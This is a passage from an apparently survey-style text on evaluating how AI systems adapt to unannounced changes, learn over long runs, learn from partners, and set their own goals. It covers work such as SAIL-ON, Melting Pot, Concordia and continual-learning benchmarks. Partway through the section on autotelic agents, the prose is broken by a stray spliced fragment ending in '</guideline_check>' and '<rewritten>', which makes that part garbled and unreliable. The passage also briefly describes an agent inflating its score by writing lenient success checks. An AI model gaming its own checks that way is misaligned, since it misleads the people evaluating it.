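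In tests of this kind, a novelty is a change that the system was neither trained on nor told about. SAIL-ON defined novelties as situations that violate the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. A working group sorted them into eight levels. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, built an example of each in a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs:

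| Level | Example in the game |
|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | A fan appears and blows things sideways |
| Actions | A column of rising air, already in the game, pushes harder |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects repel one another and attract other things |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
| Environments | Gravity points upwards |
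| Goals | The column of air now pushes things down |
| Events | A storm starts once the first bird is gone |

The levels do not run from easy to hard. Reversing gravity changes almost every shot, whereas a new colour may change nothing that matters. (The "agents" here are simple forces, so this version of the test has little to do with changes that other people cause.)

Each trial begins with normal tasks. The novelty appears at a random point and stays until the end of the trial. The agent then returns to its original state for the next trial, so it can't carry over what it learned. Gamage and colleagues designed the tasks so that every solution involves the novelty and the old solution no longer works. A drawback they point out is that an agent can detect the change simply by noticing that its usual shot has stopped working.

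They score detection by how many trials are correctly detected and by the detection delay. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports the novelty after it appears and has raised no false alarm before. The detection delay is the average number of novel tasks before the agent reports the novelty, counting only correctly detected trials.

Detection rate and average delay have to be read together. Suppose one agent detects the change after one task in one trial and after three in another, raises a false alarm in a third trial, and notices nothing in a fourth. Its detection rate is 50% and its average delay is two tasks. A second agent detects all four changes, after one, three, six and ten tasks. Its average delay is five tasks, which looks worse only because it also detected the two changes that the first agent missed.

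To measure performance after the change, the testers calculate the share of all novel tasks that the agent passes and the share it passes near the end of the trial. An agent that fails the first five of ten novel tasks and passes the other five gets 50% overall and 100% at the end, which shows recovery. An agent that passes every other task gets about 50% on both measures, which doesn't. AutumnBench's test of changed rules only requires the agent to identify when the change happens, so it can't distinguish between these two agents.

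People did far better than any of the 11 computer agents that Gamage and colleagues tested. Some agents that played the normal game well did much worse after a novelty, and those that did adapt typically did so more slowly than people. The learning agents even received a signal when the novelty arrived.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best in one round of tests on another SAIL-ON domain, the board game Monopoly. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents, and at some point the evaluators changed the rules or the board. They kept the list of possible changes secret from the teams. In these tests they used three types of change: new kinds of property or action ("class"), changed values such as rents ("attribute"), and rearrangements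 such as a new order of properties on the board ("representation").

| Change | Trials correctly detected | Games won after the change | Games won by best rival team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
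| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

How well the agent detected a change evidently had little to do with how well it coped. It correctly detected the hard rearrangements in only a third of trials but still won more games than before. It was better at detecting the hard class changes, but its win rate fell sharply.

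The agent's design helps explain this. It looks one move ahead and values each resulting position with a formula that uses the current rents, prices and dice odds. The game supplies some of these numbers directly, so if a rent doubles, the agent uses the new rent and adjusts its play without having learned anything in the usual sense. It has to learn other changes from experience. If the dice are loaded, for example, it learns the new odds by counting rolls.

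A deeper objection to tests like these is that nobody can list novelties in advance. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) raises this objection to any theory that generates novelties by applying a defined set of changes to a defined world. Such a theory can produce only a closed set of worlds, however large, and a developer could in principle prepare a system for all of them. The evaluators' secrecy makes this harder in practice, but good results on eight levels are still only evidence about changes that resemble those eight.

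The same paper distinguishes novelty in the world from novelty in what the agent observes and novelty in the agent's internal state. A faulty sensor can produce an observation the agent has never had, even though nothing in the world has changed. The world may also change in a way that doesn't affect the agent's task. A tester who wants to count false alarms has to decide which kinds of novelty the agent should report.

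### Language-model agents over long runs

A language-model agent can learn in ways that the earlier systems couldn't. It can keep its whole history in its context, the text the model takes in before each reply, or write notes for later. Its behaviour can therefore improve without any change to its weights.

LifelongAgentBench, a benchmark from 2025, gives such agents sequences of related tasks in interactive environments and checks whether they accumulate knowledge. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) object in *Continual Learning Bench* that LifelongAgentBench is built around predefined skills, such as named database operations. A strong model may already know these skills, so a high score could reflect its training rather than what it learned during the test.

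Asawa and colleagues' benchmark uses environments with regularities that a model can't know beforehand. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The names are deliberately obscure (a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified), and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong. The other five tasks involve software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, poker and sales forecasts.

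To separate learning from general ability, the testers run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts every problem afresh. The difference between the two rewards is the gain, which they divide by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

Suppose an agent needs 12 of its 15 queries when it starts afresh, for a reward of 0.2, and six when it can use its experience, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, the normalized gain is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 50%.

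Averaged over the six tasks, the gains were much lower than that:

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Company's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – | – |

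With "full history", the model receives everything that has happened so far, as long as it fits in the context window. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. In their results, the full history did better than ACE, which was also the most expensive system, and better than the notepad with two of the three models. But Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad. A safer conclusion is that none of these memory systems clearly improved on keeping the full history, at least in runs of up to 90 problems, which were short enough for most of the history to fit in the context window.

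The average also combines very different results across tasks. The best system learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all in poker, software and the outbreak task. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even though feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. The gain on the first problem after a change measures how much old knowledge is still useful, and the gain on later problems measures how well the system learns the new conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain on the first problem but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history made almost all of its gain on later problems. This resembles the trade-off in the DARPA programme between retaining old knowledge and acquiring new knowledge, although the mechanism is completely different.

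All the learning in these results came from stored text, because the benchmark's first round included no system that changes its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which runs eleven models in four harnesses through a fixed sequence of tasks, also keeps the weights frozen and lets only the harness carry information forward. Such agents can't lose plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' sense. Their equivalent problems are notes that omit something important, a history too long for the context, and old beliefs that the agent fails to discard. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents get better at machine learning research over a series of projects, and mentions another benchmark, FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events as the news arrives in order.

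*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents the most informative recent test of unannounced changes, using agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The researchers start from a successful solution to a task and identify a condition it depends on, such as the agent being able to save files in a certain folder. They then remove that condition, in this example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions. They keep the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of several attempts.

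All seven models tested did worse on the altered tasks. On the largest of the three task sets, GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and GPT-5.4-mini from 94.5% to 61.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started lower, at 89.4%, but fell only to 74.2%. Success on the unaltered tasks was therefore a poor predictor of which of these models would cope better with a change.

The size of these drops is weak evidence of how often ordinary changes would break an agent, because the researchers deliberately chose changes that break the usual solution. Comparing the models and analysing where they failed is more useful. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 worked out the cause in 78.5% of runs and changed its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated what had just failed.

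In SAIL-ON, the Monopoly agents played the normal game before the changed one. Singh and colleagues' agents never use the unaltered computer during the test, so the change contradicts an expectation from their training. The test therefore measures recovery from a wrong assumption, but not how a system gives up something it has recently learned for itself.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of updating a model's weights before the evaluation. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 normal tasks raised its score from 36.3% to 56.9% on normal tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, the model scored about the same on normal tasks and 27.6% on altered ones. This is evidence that developers can train a model to adapt better, although the same procedure produced the alterations for both training and testing.

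None of these agents used the strongest models of December 2026, so the figures here may already understate what current models can do.

### Controls for a long test

A long run is hard to repeat, because one different action early on can lead to a completely different history. The remedy is to run many lifetimes from the same saved starting point and report how much they vary. Dohare and colleagues averaged 100 runs of the ant experiment with changing friction. This quickly gets expensive with language models, and Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times per task. Their 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 with its full history is 11% to about 29%, which is too wide to rank it against most of the other systems.

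The order of tasks can also affect the result. Learning tennis might help someone with badminton more than learning badminton would help with tennis, and a benchmark with one fixed order would measure only one of these effects. Testers can shuffle the order between runs, as both the DARPA programme and Asawa and colleagues did. When comparing two systems, they should give both the same set of orders so that neither gets an easier sequence by luck.

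A change in the environment may make a task easier. The Monopoly agent's win rate rose from 76.5% to 94.4% after one group of changes, and the agent is unlikely to have become a much better player mid-trial. SAIL-ON's measure of reaction divided the agent's win rate after the change by a standard agent's win rate before it, so an easier game would raise the score. Also running the standard agent in the changed game would show how much of the rise came from the game.

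A change can also make a task harder for everyone, even a system that understands the change perfectly. To account for this, Singh and colleagues added a version in which the instructions state exactly what has changed. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. The rest of the drop came from the difficulty of acting under the new conditions rather than from a failure to notice or diagnose the change.

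A change that surprises a test's designers may be familiar to a model trained on the internet. Upward gravity was new to Gamage and colleagues' game-playing agents, but a language model's training data will include many descriptions of it. Asawa and colleagues require every system to start well below the maximum score, which rules out tasks a model can already do. But a model may still recognise a familiar pattern after one clue and then appear to have learned it. A tester could pair each natural change with an arbitrary one of similar size, for instance by making gravity depend on an object's colour. If a system copes only with the natural change, it is probably relying on its earlier training. Keeping the changes secret doesn't rule out practice on similar ones, and the same is true of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games.

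Finally, a capable system can look adaptive without learning anything. A driver who always brakes gently when the wheels slip will handle the tenth icy road of the winter just as they handled the first. That is often good enough, but it isn't evidence of learning. Asawa and colleagues compare the system with a copy that starts each problem afresh. This is the right control because the copy has all the same abilities and lacks only the experience. The comparison can also show whether experience hurts performance. If the copy does better just after a change, the original is probably relying on outdated knowledge.

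However, the usefulness of this comparison depends on how well the copy without experience performs. In the database task, that copy often scored zero, so much of the measured gain came from avoiding complete failures rather than from steady improvement. As in Li and colleagues' text games, an agent that does well from the start has little left to gain, so a low gain doesn't show that it can't learn.

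## Learning from and with others

In the tests described so far, a tester changes the environment, but in the human niche, as Oudeyer describes it, much of the change comes from other people. To cope, a system has to follow what a partner is paying attention to, learn from teachers, work with strangers and pick up their conventions. To take part in culture as people do, it also has to pass on what it has worked out.

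### A simulated teacher

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed a "simulated ecosystem" for training and testing machines, six years before Oudeyer said that the field lacked one. It consists of a learner, which is the system under test, a teacher and an environment. The teacher is a simple program that sets tasks, gives rewards and answers questions. The environment is a grid world that exists only as text, with walls, water and objects such as apples. The learner sends and receives only bits, so it first has to discover that the stream contains letters and words.

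The lessons build on one another. At first the teacher rewards the learner for repeating a command such as "I move". Later the teacher rewards the command only if it has the intended effect, so walking into a wall earns no reward. Then the teacher introduces names for longer sequences, such as "find an apple".

The learner must also learn that asking for help is worthwhile. The teacher first rewards it for asking how to find an apple and following the directions, then sets tasks that it could complete by wandering around, but much faster by asking. A learner's score is the number of new tasks it completes in a fixed time, so one that asks good questions will beat one that searches blindly. There is no separate training phase, and every failed attempt uses up time.

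Mikolov and colleagues wanted to hold a public competition. Developers would have access to the environment for a limited period, and their learners would then face considerably different tasks. For example, the teacher might speak a new language, or the learner might have to buy and sell things without having encountered the rules of trade before.

Two years later, *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) presented an open-source platform for such tasks and a simple starter set. In one starter task, the environment describes a pattern such as "C or D", asks whether the string CCCC fits it, and then tells the learner in simple English whether its answer was right. The starter set kept the instructions and feedback but had no world to explore. Baroni and colleagues still conjectured that existing methods would need astronomical numbers of examples to solve it.

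The roadmap saved reading for a late stage, but language models now learn from enormous amounts of text at the start. A current model would understand "find an apple" immediately, so most of the early lessons would no longer test learning unless the teacher spoke an invented language.

However capable the learner is, the scripted teacher rewards only responses that exactly match a short list, and it can process only a fixed set of questions. It can't recognise a good answer its programmers didn't expect, or work out what a confused learner has misunderstood.

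### Following a pointing finger

Oudeyer's group built a set of social tests, which Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) describe in *The SocialAI School*. They distinguish how a group of agents creates a culture, which most work on groups of agents had studied, from how a newcomer enters an existing culture, as every infant must.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that at around nine months, infants begin to share goals and attention with a partner, and both partners know that they are doing so. At around three years, he argues, children also begin to understand norms as the way "we" do things. Jerome Bruner, also a psychologist, studied how adults help children learn. Adults use routines with a stable structure, such as peekaboo. They also do the difficult parts of a task themselves until the child can take over, which psychologists call scaffolding.

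Pointing is a good test of this kind of understanding because the same gesture can mean almost anything. If an adult hides a toy in one of two boxes and points to a box, a 14-month-old will look for the toy there. The child has to infer why the adult is pointing. Kovač and colleagues turned this into a task for machines:

1. The agent enters a room with a scripted partner and two similar objects, such as boxes. One of them gives access to an apple.
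2. In most versions, the partner waits until the agent makes eye contact.
3. The partner walks to a place from which it can point clearly, and points to the correct object.
4. The agent uses one of the objects. If it chooses correctly, it can eat the apple, and it earns more for taking fewer steps. If it chooses wrongly, both objects lock and it gets nothing.

A reinforcement learning agent learned to follow a partner's pointing to five kinds of object. It also learned to use a door, in a room with only one door and no partner. In the test, the partner pointed to one of two doors. The agent succeeded 95.2% of the time in training and 45.2% of the time in the test, about what guessing would achieve. It couldn't combine following pointing with using doors.

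Another experiment tested whether an agent learns about its partner's role in a joint task. One player pushes a marble across the room, and the other then pushes it to a machine that produces apples for both. Children who have played one role in a similar task learn the other role faster. Kovač and colleagues tested for this by comparing an agent trained with a partner to a control agent that had learned how marbles and machines work but had never had a partner. The agent trained with a partner learned the new role slightly more slowly than the control. They suggest that this agent had got used to waiting for someone else to move first.

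Kovač and colleagues also tried language models on a simpler task, in which the partner names the colour of the correct box. GPT-4 succeeded in 75% of 20 test rooms after reading five worked examples, and no other model got above 25%. When the examples involved other objects, GPT-4's success rate fell to 55%. They conclude that GPT-4 was guessing, but the drop is only four rooms and could be due to chance.

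The results are mainly of historical interest, because the agents were small networks trained from scratch and the language models date from 2023 or earlier. The designs are still useful, especially the control agent that has full information about the task but none about the partner.

### Working with strangers

Agents that train together can get used to one another's habits and then fail with other partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents Melting Pot, which measures whether agents can work with partners they have never met.

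Each test in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) combines a "substrate", meaning a world and its rules, with a "background population" of agents that the testers have trained. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns nothing. Developers can train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test. One member of that population cleans only when others are cleaning. The paper explains that agents know the substrate beforehand so that the test isolates their response to unfamiliar social situations.

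Some tests put a few of the developer's agents among a majority of unfamiliar ones to see whether the newcomers can adapt to the group's habits. Others make the developer's agents the majority to see whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. A third kind uses only copies of a single agent, which shows whether that agent relies on others to do part of the work.

To compute a score, the testers average the rewards of the developer's agents and leave out those of the background population. They then rescale the result separately for each test:

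score = (average reward − lowest average) ÷ (highest average − lowest average)

The lowest and highest averages come from all the agents in the comparison, including one that acts at random and usually one that has trained directly on the test. Suppose three agents earn 30, 20 and 10 from a developer's population, for an average of 20. If the lowest average in the comparison is 4 and the highest is 44, the score is (20 − 4)/(44 − 4), or 0.4. If someone later adds a population that averages 84, the score for the same play falls to (20 − 4)/(84 − 4), or 0.2. The score therefore measures performance relative to a particular group of competitors and doesn't indicate how well people would do.

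Because the score leaves out the background population, agents can do well at their partners' expense. Leibo and colleagues suggest also reporting how much the partners earn and how evenly they share it.

The researchers trained agents with three standard learning methods, each in a selfish version and a version in which agents shared their rewards. In two coordination games, sharing agents trained with two of the methods did about as well as selfish ones during training but much worse with strangers. The sharing agents had met only cooperative partners, so strangers could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only the sharing agents did significantly better than random play. An agent that works well with strangers has to judge when to cooperate, and neither kind of training taught this reliably.

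The Concordia contest applies the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) extends Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in many environments to achieving them with many different partners. Agents haggle over fruit, decide whether to join a strike, choose a pub with friends, negotiate an alliance between villages or compete in a reality show. They interact in text, and a simulated game master decides the outcome of each action.

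In 2024, 25 teams took part in the contest. Every team used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only the harness around it. This made the contest fair and affordable, but the results compare harnesses rather than models.

On 14 hidden scenarios, the average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible. One advantage of this scale over Melting Pot's is that a new competitor doesn't change anyone else's result. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple "rational agent". Several contestants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, so some harnesses had probably become too specialised.

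Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest measures what they intended, but having only five settings weakens this evidence. Their description lists following conventions only for the reality show, so anything else that made that setting difficult could also explain the lower scores associated with that label.

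A score of 0.426 for a small model from 2024 says very little about the best models of December 2026.

### Learning by watching

Melting Pot and Concordia reward agents for getting along with others, which is possible without learning anything from them. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether an agent can acquire knowledge from someone else. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains the design in detail.

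The agent moves through a hilly 3D world that contains several coloured spheres. It earns a point for each sphere it enters in the correct order and loses a point for a mistake, but nobody tells it the order. With five spheres there are 24 possible cycles, of which two are correct, so a random guess is right one time in 12. The agent can follow an expert who knows the order, but the expert later disappears and the agent has to continue alone.

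An agent could do well here without learning from the expert. It might have memorised routes in training, so the testers used new worlds and new orders and froze the agent's network. It might also behave differently when it isn't alone. To rule this out, the testers borrowed a method from studies of animal imitation. The two correct cycles follow the same route in opposite directions. They are equally difficult and earn equal rewards, but the expert shows only one. An agent that works out the order by itself should choose each direction about equally often, so one that consistently goes the expert's way must have got the direction from the expert.

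The trained agent consistently followed the expert's route and remembered it long after the expert had left. It could also learn from a human player, even though it was trained without human data. This is good evidence that the agent can learn from a demonstration, at least for routes.

But the agent only copies the route, whereas cultural evolution also requires learners to improve on what they copy. To test for both abilities, an evaluator could set up a chain in which each learner watches its predecessor, practises alone for a while and then demonstrates to the next learner. The evaluator could then compare the tenth learner's performance with that of a single learner who had practised alone for ten times as long. If the chain did no better, the learners would be preserving knowledge without adding to it.

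### Learning a convention or recalling one

Conventions are useful for tests because they are arbitrary, so nobody can work out by reasoning whether a particular group bows or shakes hands. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language-model agents would form a convention without anyone organising it.

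In the standard set-up, 24 copies of a model play in random pairs. Each player in a pair chooses one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each copy remembers its last five rounds, including what its partners chose. The instructions describe a game between two players and don't mention a group.

Groups of agents running the same model settled on a single letter for all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds for three of them. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

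Some letters were more likely to win than others. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A preference for M appeared as the agents gained experience. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Over successive rounds, this difference pushed the whole group towards M. Testing a single agent in its first round would not have revealed this preference.

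The researchers also planted agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. Laboratory experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. For the models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q switched to M with no planted agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been recalling published research. They showed the instructions to 14 models and asked whether the game was familiar. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that had worked, and many predicted that the players would settle on one option. A group of agents that reproduces the behaviour described in its training data for such games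 would look just like a group that forms its own convention.

Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the training data can't tell the agents which letter their group will choose. They also asked models how many players were involved, and every answer was two. If agents had stuck with the first letter that worked, as the models recommended when asked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Planted agents also could not have overturned a convention.

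Both sides are partly right. The agents must have learned the particular letter from their partners, but they could easily have got their strategy for choosing it from training data. After one round, Llama 3.1 agents kept a successful letter 99% of the time and switched to their partner's letter after a failure 97% of the time. People also bring such knowledge with them, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students coordinate better than others.

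A test of whether an agent learns conventions could use the same control as the experiment with the spheres. A tester would put one copy of the agent into a group that uses Q and another into a group that uses M, and check whether each adopts its group's convention. Both groups are necessary. Going by the results above, Llama 3.1 would probably fit in well with a group that uses M, so a tester who tried only that group would credit it with learning a convention it already favored. Swapping the two copies halfway through would show whether they can give up one convention for another.

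To test the strategy as well, Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, which they consider difficult because it would also have to model something interesting about human society. A game for testing machines only has to be unfamiliar, and learnable by people who play it under the same conditions.

### The choice of partners

Every score in these tests depends on who the partners are. Suppose a trusting agent earns 3 points with a cooperative partner and 0 with one who exploits it, while a cautious agent earns 2 and 1. If 80% of partners are cooperative, the trusting agent averages 2.4 points and the cautious one 1.8. If only 40% are, the cautious agent ranks higher, averaging 1.4 points to the trusting agent's 1.2. Testers face the same problem when choosing environments, and they can deal with it in a similar way here, by publishing the mix of partners and reporting results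 for each type.

Tests with simulated partners are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but the partners may not behave like people. Scripted partners, as in the SocialAI School, do only what their programmers thought of. Language models are more flexible, but the thresholds of 2% and 67% suggest that groups of them can respond to pressure quite differently from groups of people. Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game about trust, behaved neither like typical people nor like perfectly rational players. An agent could learn to get on well with simulated people by exploiting habits that real people don't have.

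Recordings of people can be used to test imitation, but not conversation or negotiation, because a recording can't react to what the agent does. Bhoopchand and colleagues, for example, evaluated their agent throughout training by recording a team member completing each route and replaying the movements as the expert for the agent to imitate.

Real people react, and they also learn. If a person and a system work together for ten sessions and improve, the improvement may be entirely the person's. A tester can separate the two by exchanging partners afterwards. Suppose new pairs score 40, experienced pairs score 70, and the exchanged pairs score as follows:

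| | New person | Experienced person |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the system | 40 | 65 |
| Experienced system | 45 | 70 |

An experienced person does 25 points better than a new one, whichever copy of the system they work with. The system's experience adds only 5 points. A tester who hadn't swapped the partners might have credited the system with all 30 points.

### Testing people and AI as a team

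The most direct way to find out how well a system works with people is to measure what they achieve together. Many people already work with AI, and tests of a system working alone can't show whether it asks useful questions, notices misunderstandings or explains its work so that someone can check it. A more accurate system can be a worse teammate if people can't tell when it is likely to be wrong.

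A basic experiment could give programmers real faults to fix in existing software. Some would work alone, others would work with the system, and the system would also work alone. Suppose people alone fix 50% of the faults, the system alone fixes 80%, and the team fixes 75%. The team would look successful if compared only with the people, but it does worse than the system alone, probably because the people overrule the system when it is right. Testers could also give the programmers new problems to solve on their own, before and after working with the system, to see whether they had learned from it or had only handed over the work.

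The main drawback of studies with human participants is the expense. Researchers have to recruit people, get ethical approval and pay for hours of work, and they need new participants for each version of the system because the previous ones have already learned the task. By the time they finish, the developer may have released a better model. Simulated users can help rule out bad designs, but they don't get tired or bored and are likely to lack other human weaknesses.

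People also vary widely in their knowledge of the task and their skill at using AI, so the results of a small study may reflect its participants more than the system. Random assignment and larger groups help, but they add to the expense. Some of what makes a system a good partner, such as whether people trust it the right amount, is also harder to score than the number of faults fixed.

Even a perfect measure of teamwork would not measure human-like intelligence, because a tool can make its user much more productive without learning anything about them, as a calculator does for an accountant. To find out whether a system learns from its partner, testers would have to follow the same pairs over many sessions and then swap partners, which would make an already expensive experiment several times larger.

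## Scoring behaviour without a set goal

Every test so far has a goal that someone other than the learner chose. Even in ARC-AGI-3, the designers picked the winning condition. But people also choose their own goals. A child alone with a cardboard box and some tape may make a boat, a shop or a hat, and there is no list of right answers.

A score needs a criterion, and once the criterion is fixed, a system or its developer can aim for it. Suppose a tester gives a child a box and some tape without setting a goal. If the tester gives points for boats, the task becomes boat-building. Giving points for the number of different things made is broader, but the child could score highly by taping the box in forty slightly different ways.

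It is hard to test for human-like intelligence without scoring behaviour that has no set goal, because people invent things that nobody set them as tasks. In Eppe and Oudeyer's interview, Oudeyer traces "an open-ended growth of complexity" to the way people's inventions keep changing their culture.

### Agents that set their own goals

An autotelic agent generates its own goals and learns to reach them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys such agents and treats a goal as a description, such as "the red block is on the blue one", together with a function that checks whether the agent has achieved it. The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, checks the result and learns from the attempt.

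The agent needs some way to pick. Psychologists such as Daniel Berlyne were writing about curiosity in the middle of the twentieth century, but Oudeyer says the idea stayed verbal for decades and so had little influence. In the early 2000s his group and a few others began to turn it into algorithms. The version his group favours, learning progress, directs the agent to whatever it is currently getting better or worse at:

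learning progress on a goal = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |

Suppose an agent keeps these records of its attempts:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Stack three blocks | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Stack ten blocks | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Predict a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The agent will mostly practise stacking three blocks. Once it can do that reliably, its progress falls to zero and it moves on to something else. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so the agent also goes back to practise stacking two blocks if it starts to forget how. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) used this rule in *CURIOUS*, where a simulated robot arm had to divide its time between several kinds of goal, some of them impossible.

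A simpler form of curiosity rewards an agent for finding things it can't predict. Such an agent would toss a coin forever, because it could never predict the result. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) showed this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel at random. With the television there, the agent explored the maze much more slowly.

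Learning progress is slow to measure because an agent has to try a goal several times to find out whether it is improving. With thousands of possible goals, this takes up most of its time. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) has a language-model agent predict its progress on untried goals from its progress on similar ones. In a text world with a large and changing set of goals, this agent was the only one in the comparison to master them all.

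### What the usual evaluations miss

The most direct way to evaluate an autotelic agent is to count the goals it has mastered, but the count depends on how finely the tester divides them. An agent that can push a cube to any of 900 positions would score 900, while one that can open a drawer, pour water and throw a ball would score three. The tester can merge the 900 into one, but must then decide what counts as the same skill. If the agent also writes the functions that check its success, it can raise the count by making them lenient.

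text's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
A tester can instead keep a hidden list of goals and ask the agent to achieve them after it finishes exploring. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) did something like this in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. A simulated partner described what the agent had just done, such as growing an animal, and the agent adopted these descriptions as goals. It later recombined their words into goals it had never heard, such as growing a plant. At first it brought food to the plants as well as water, because food had worked on animals, but it then learned that plants needed water. Agents that imagined goals did better on the hidden goals than agents that didn't.

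The agent can't tailor its practice to a hidden list, which is an advantage over counting. But an agent that spent its time on something excellent that the tester never thought of gets no credit. The score also combines how well the agent chose its goals with how well it learned to reach them. To separate the two, a tester can run a second copy of the agent that uses the same learning algorithm but picks its goals at random. If both copies do equally well on the hidden list, the first one's curiosity did not improve its score.

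Oudeyer's group has also compared its systems with children. When the group gave a curiosity-driven learner control of an artificial vocal tract, the learner went through phases that Oudeyer calls "very, very similar" to those of infants learning to make sounds. In other experiments, the systems discovered tool use, again with similarities to how children develop.

This is evidence about what curiosity can do, but the body may explain some of the similarity. If simple sounds are easier to produce with a human vocal tract, many kinds of learner will find them first. The random copy would be a useful control for this too. Oudeyer treats the results as hypotheses about children and says researchers are "not sure" that human curiosity works this way.

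Scoring systems by their likeness to children would also penalize a system that invented useful things in an unusual order. A language model can discuss algebra before it has ever stacked a block. *Beyond the Imitation Game* argues more generally that systems able to form their own goals may diverge from people in what they value and how they think, which would make resemblance to people a poor measure of them. This is a good reason not to use the usual timetable of childhood as the standard.

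### A formal definition of open-endedness

Open-endedness is the continued production of things that are both new and learnable, with no final goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give a formal version in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a series of things, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

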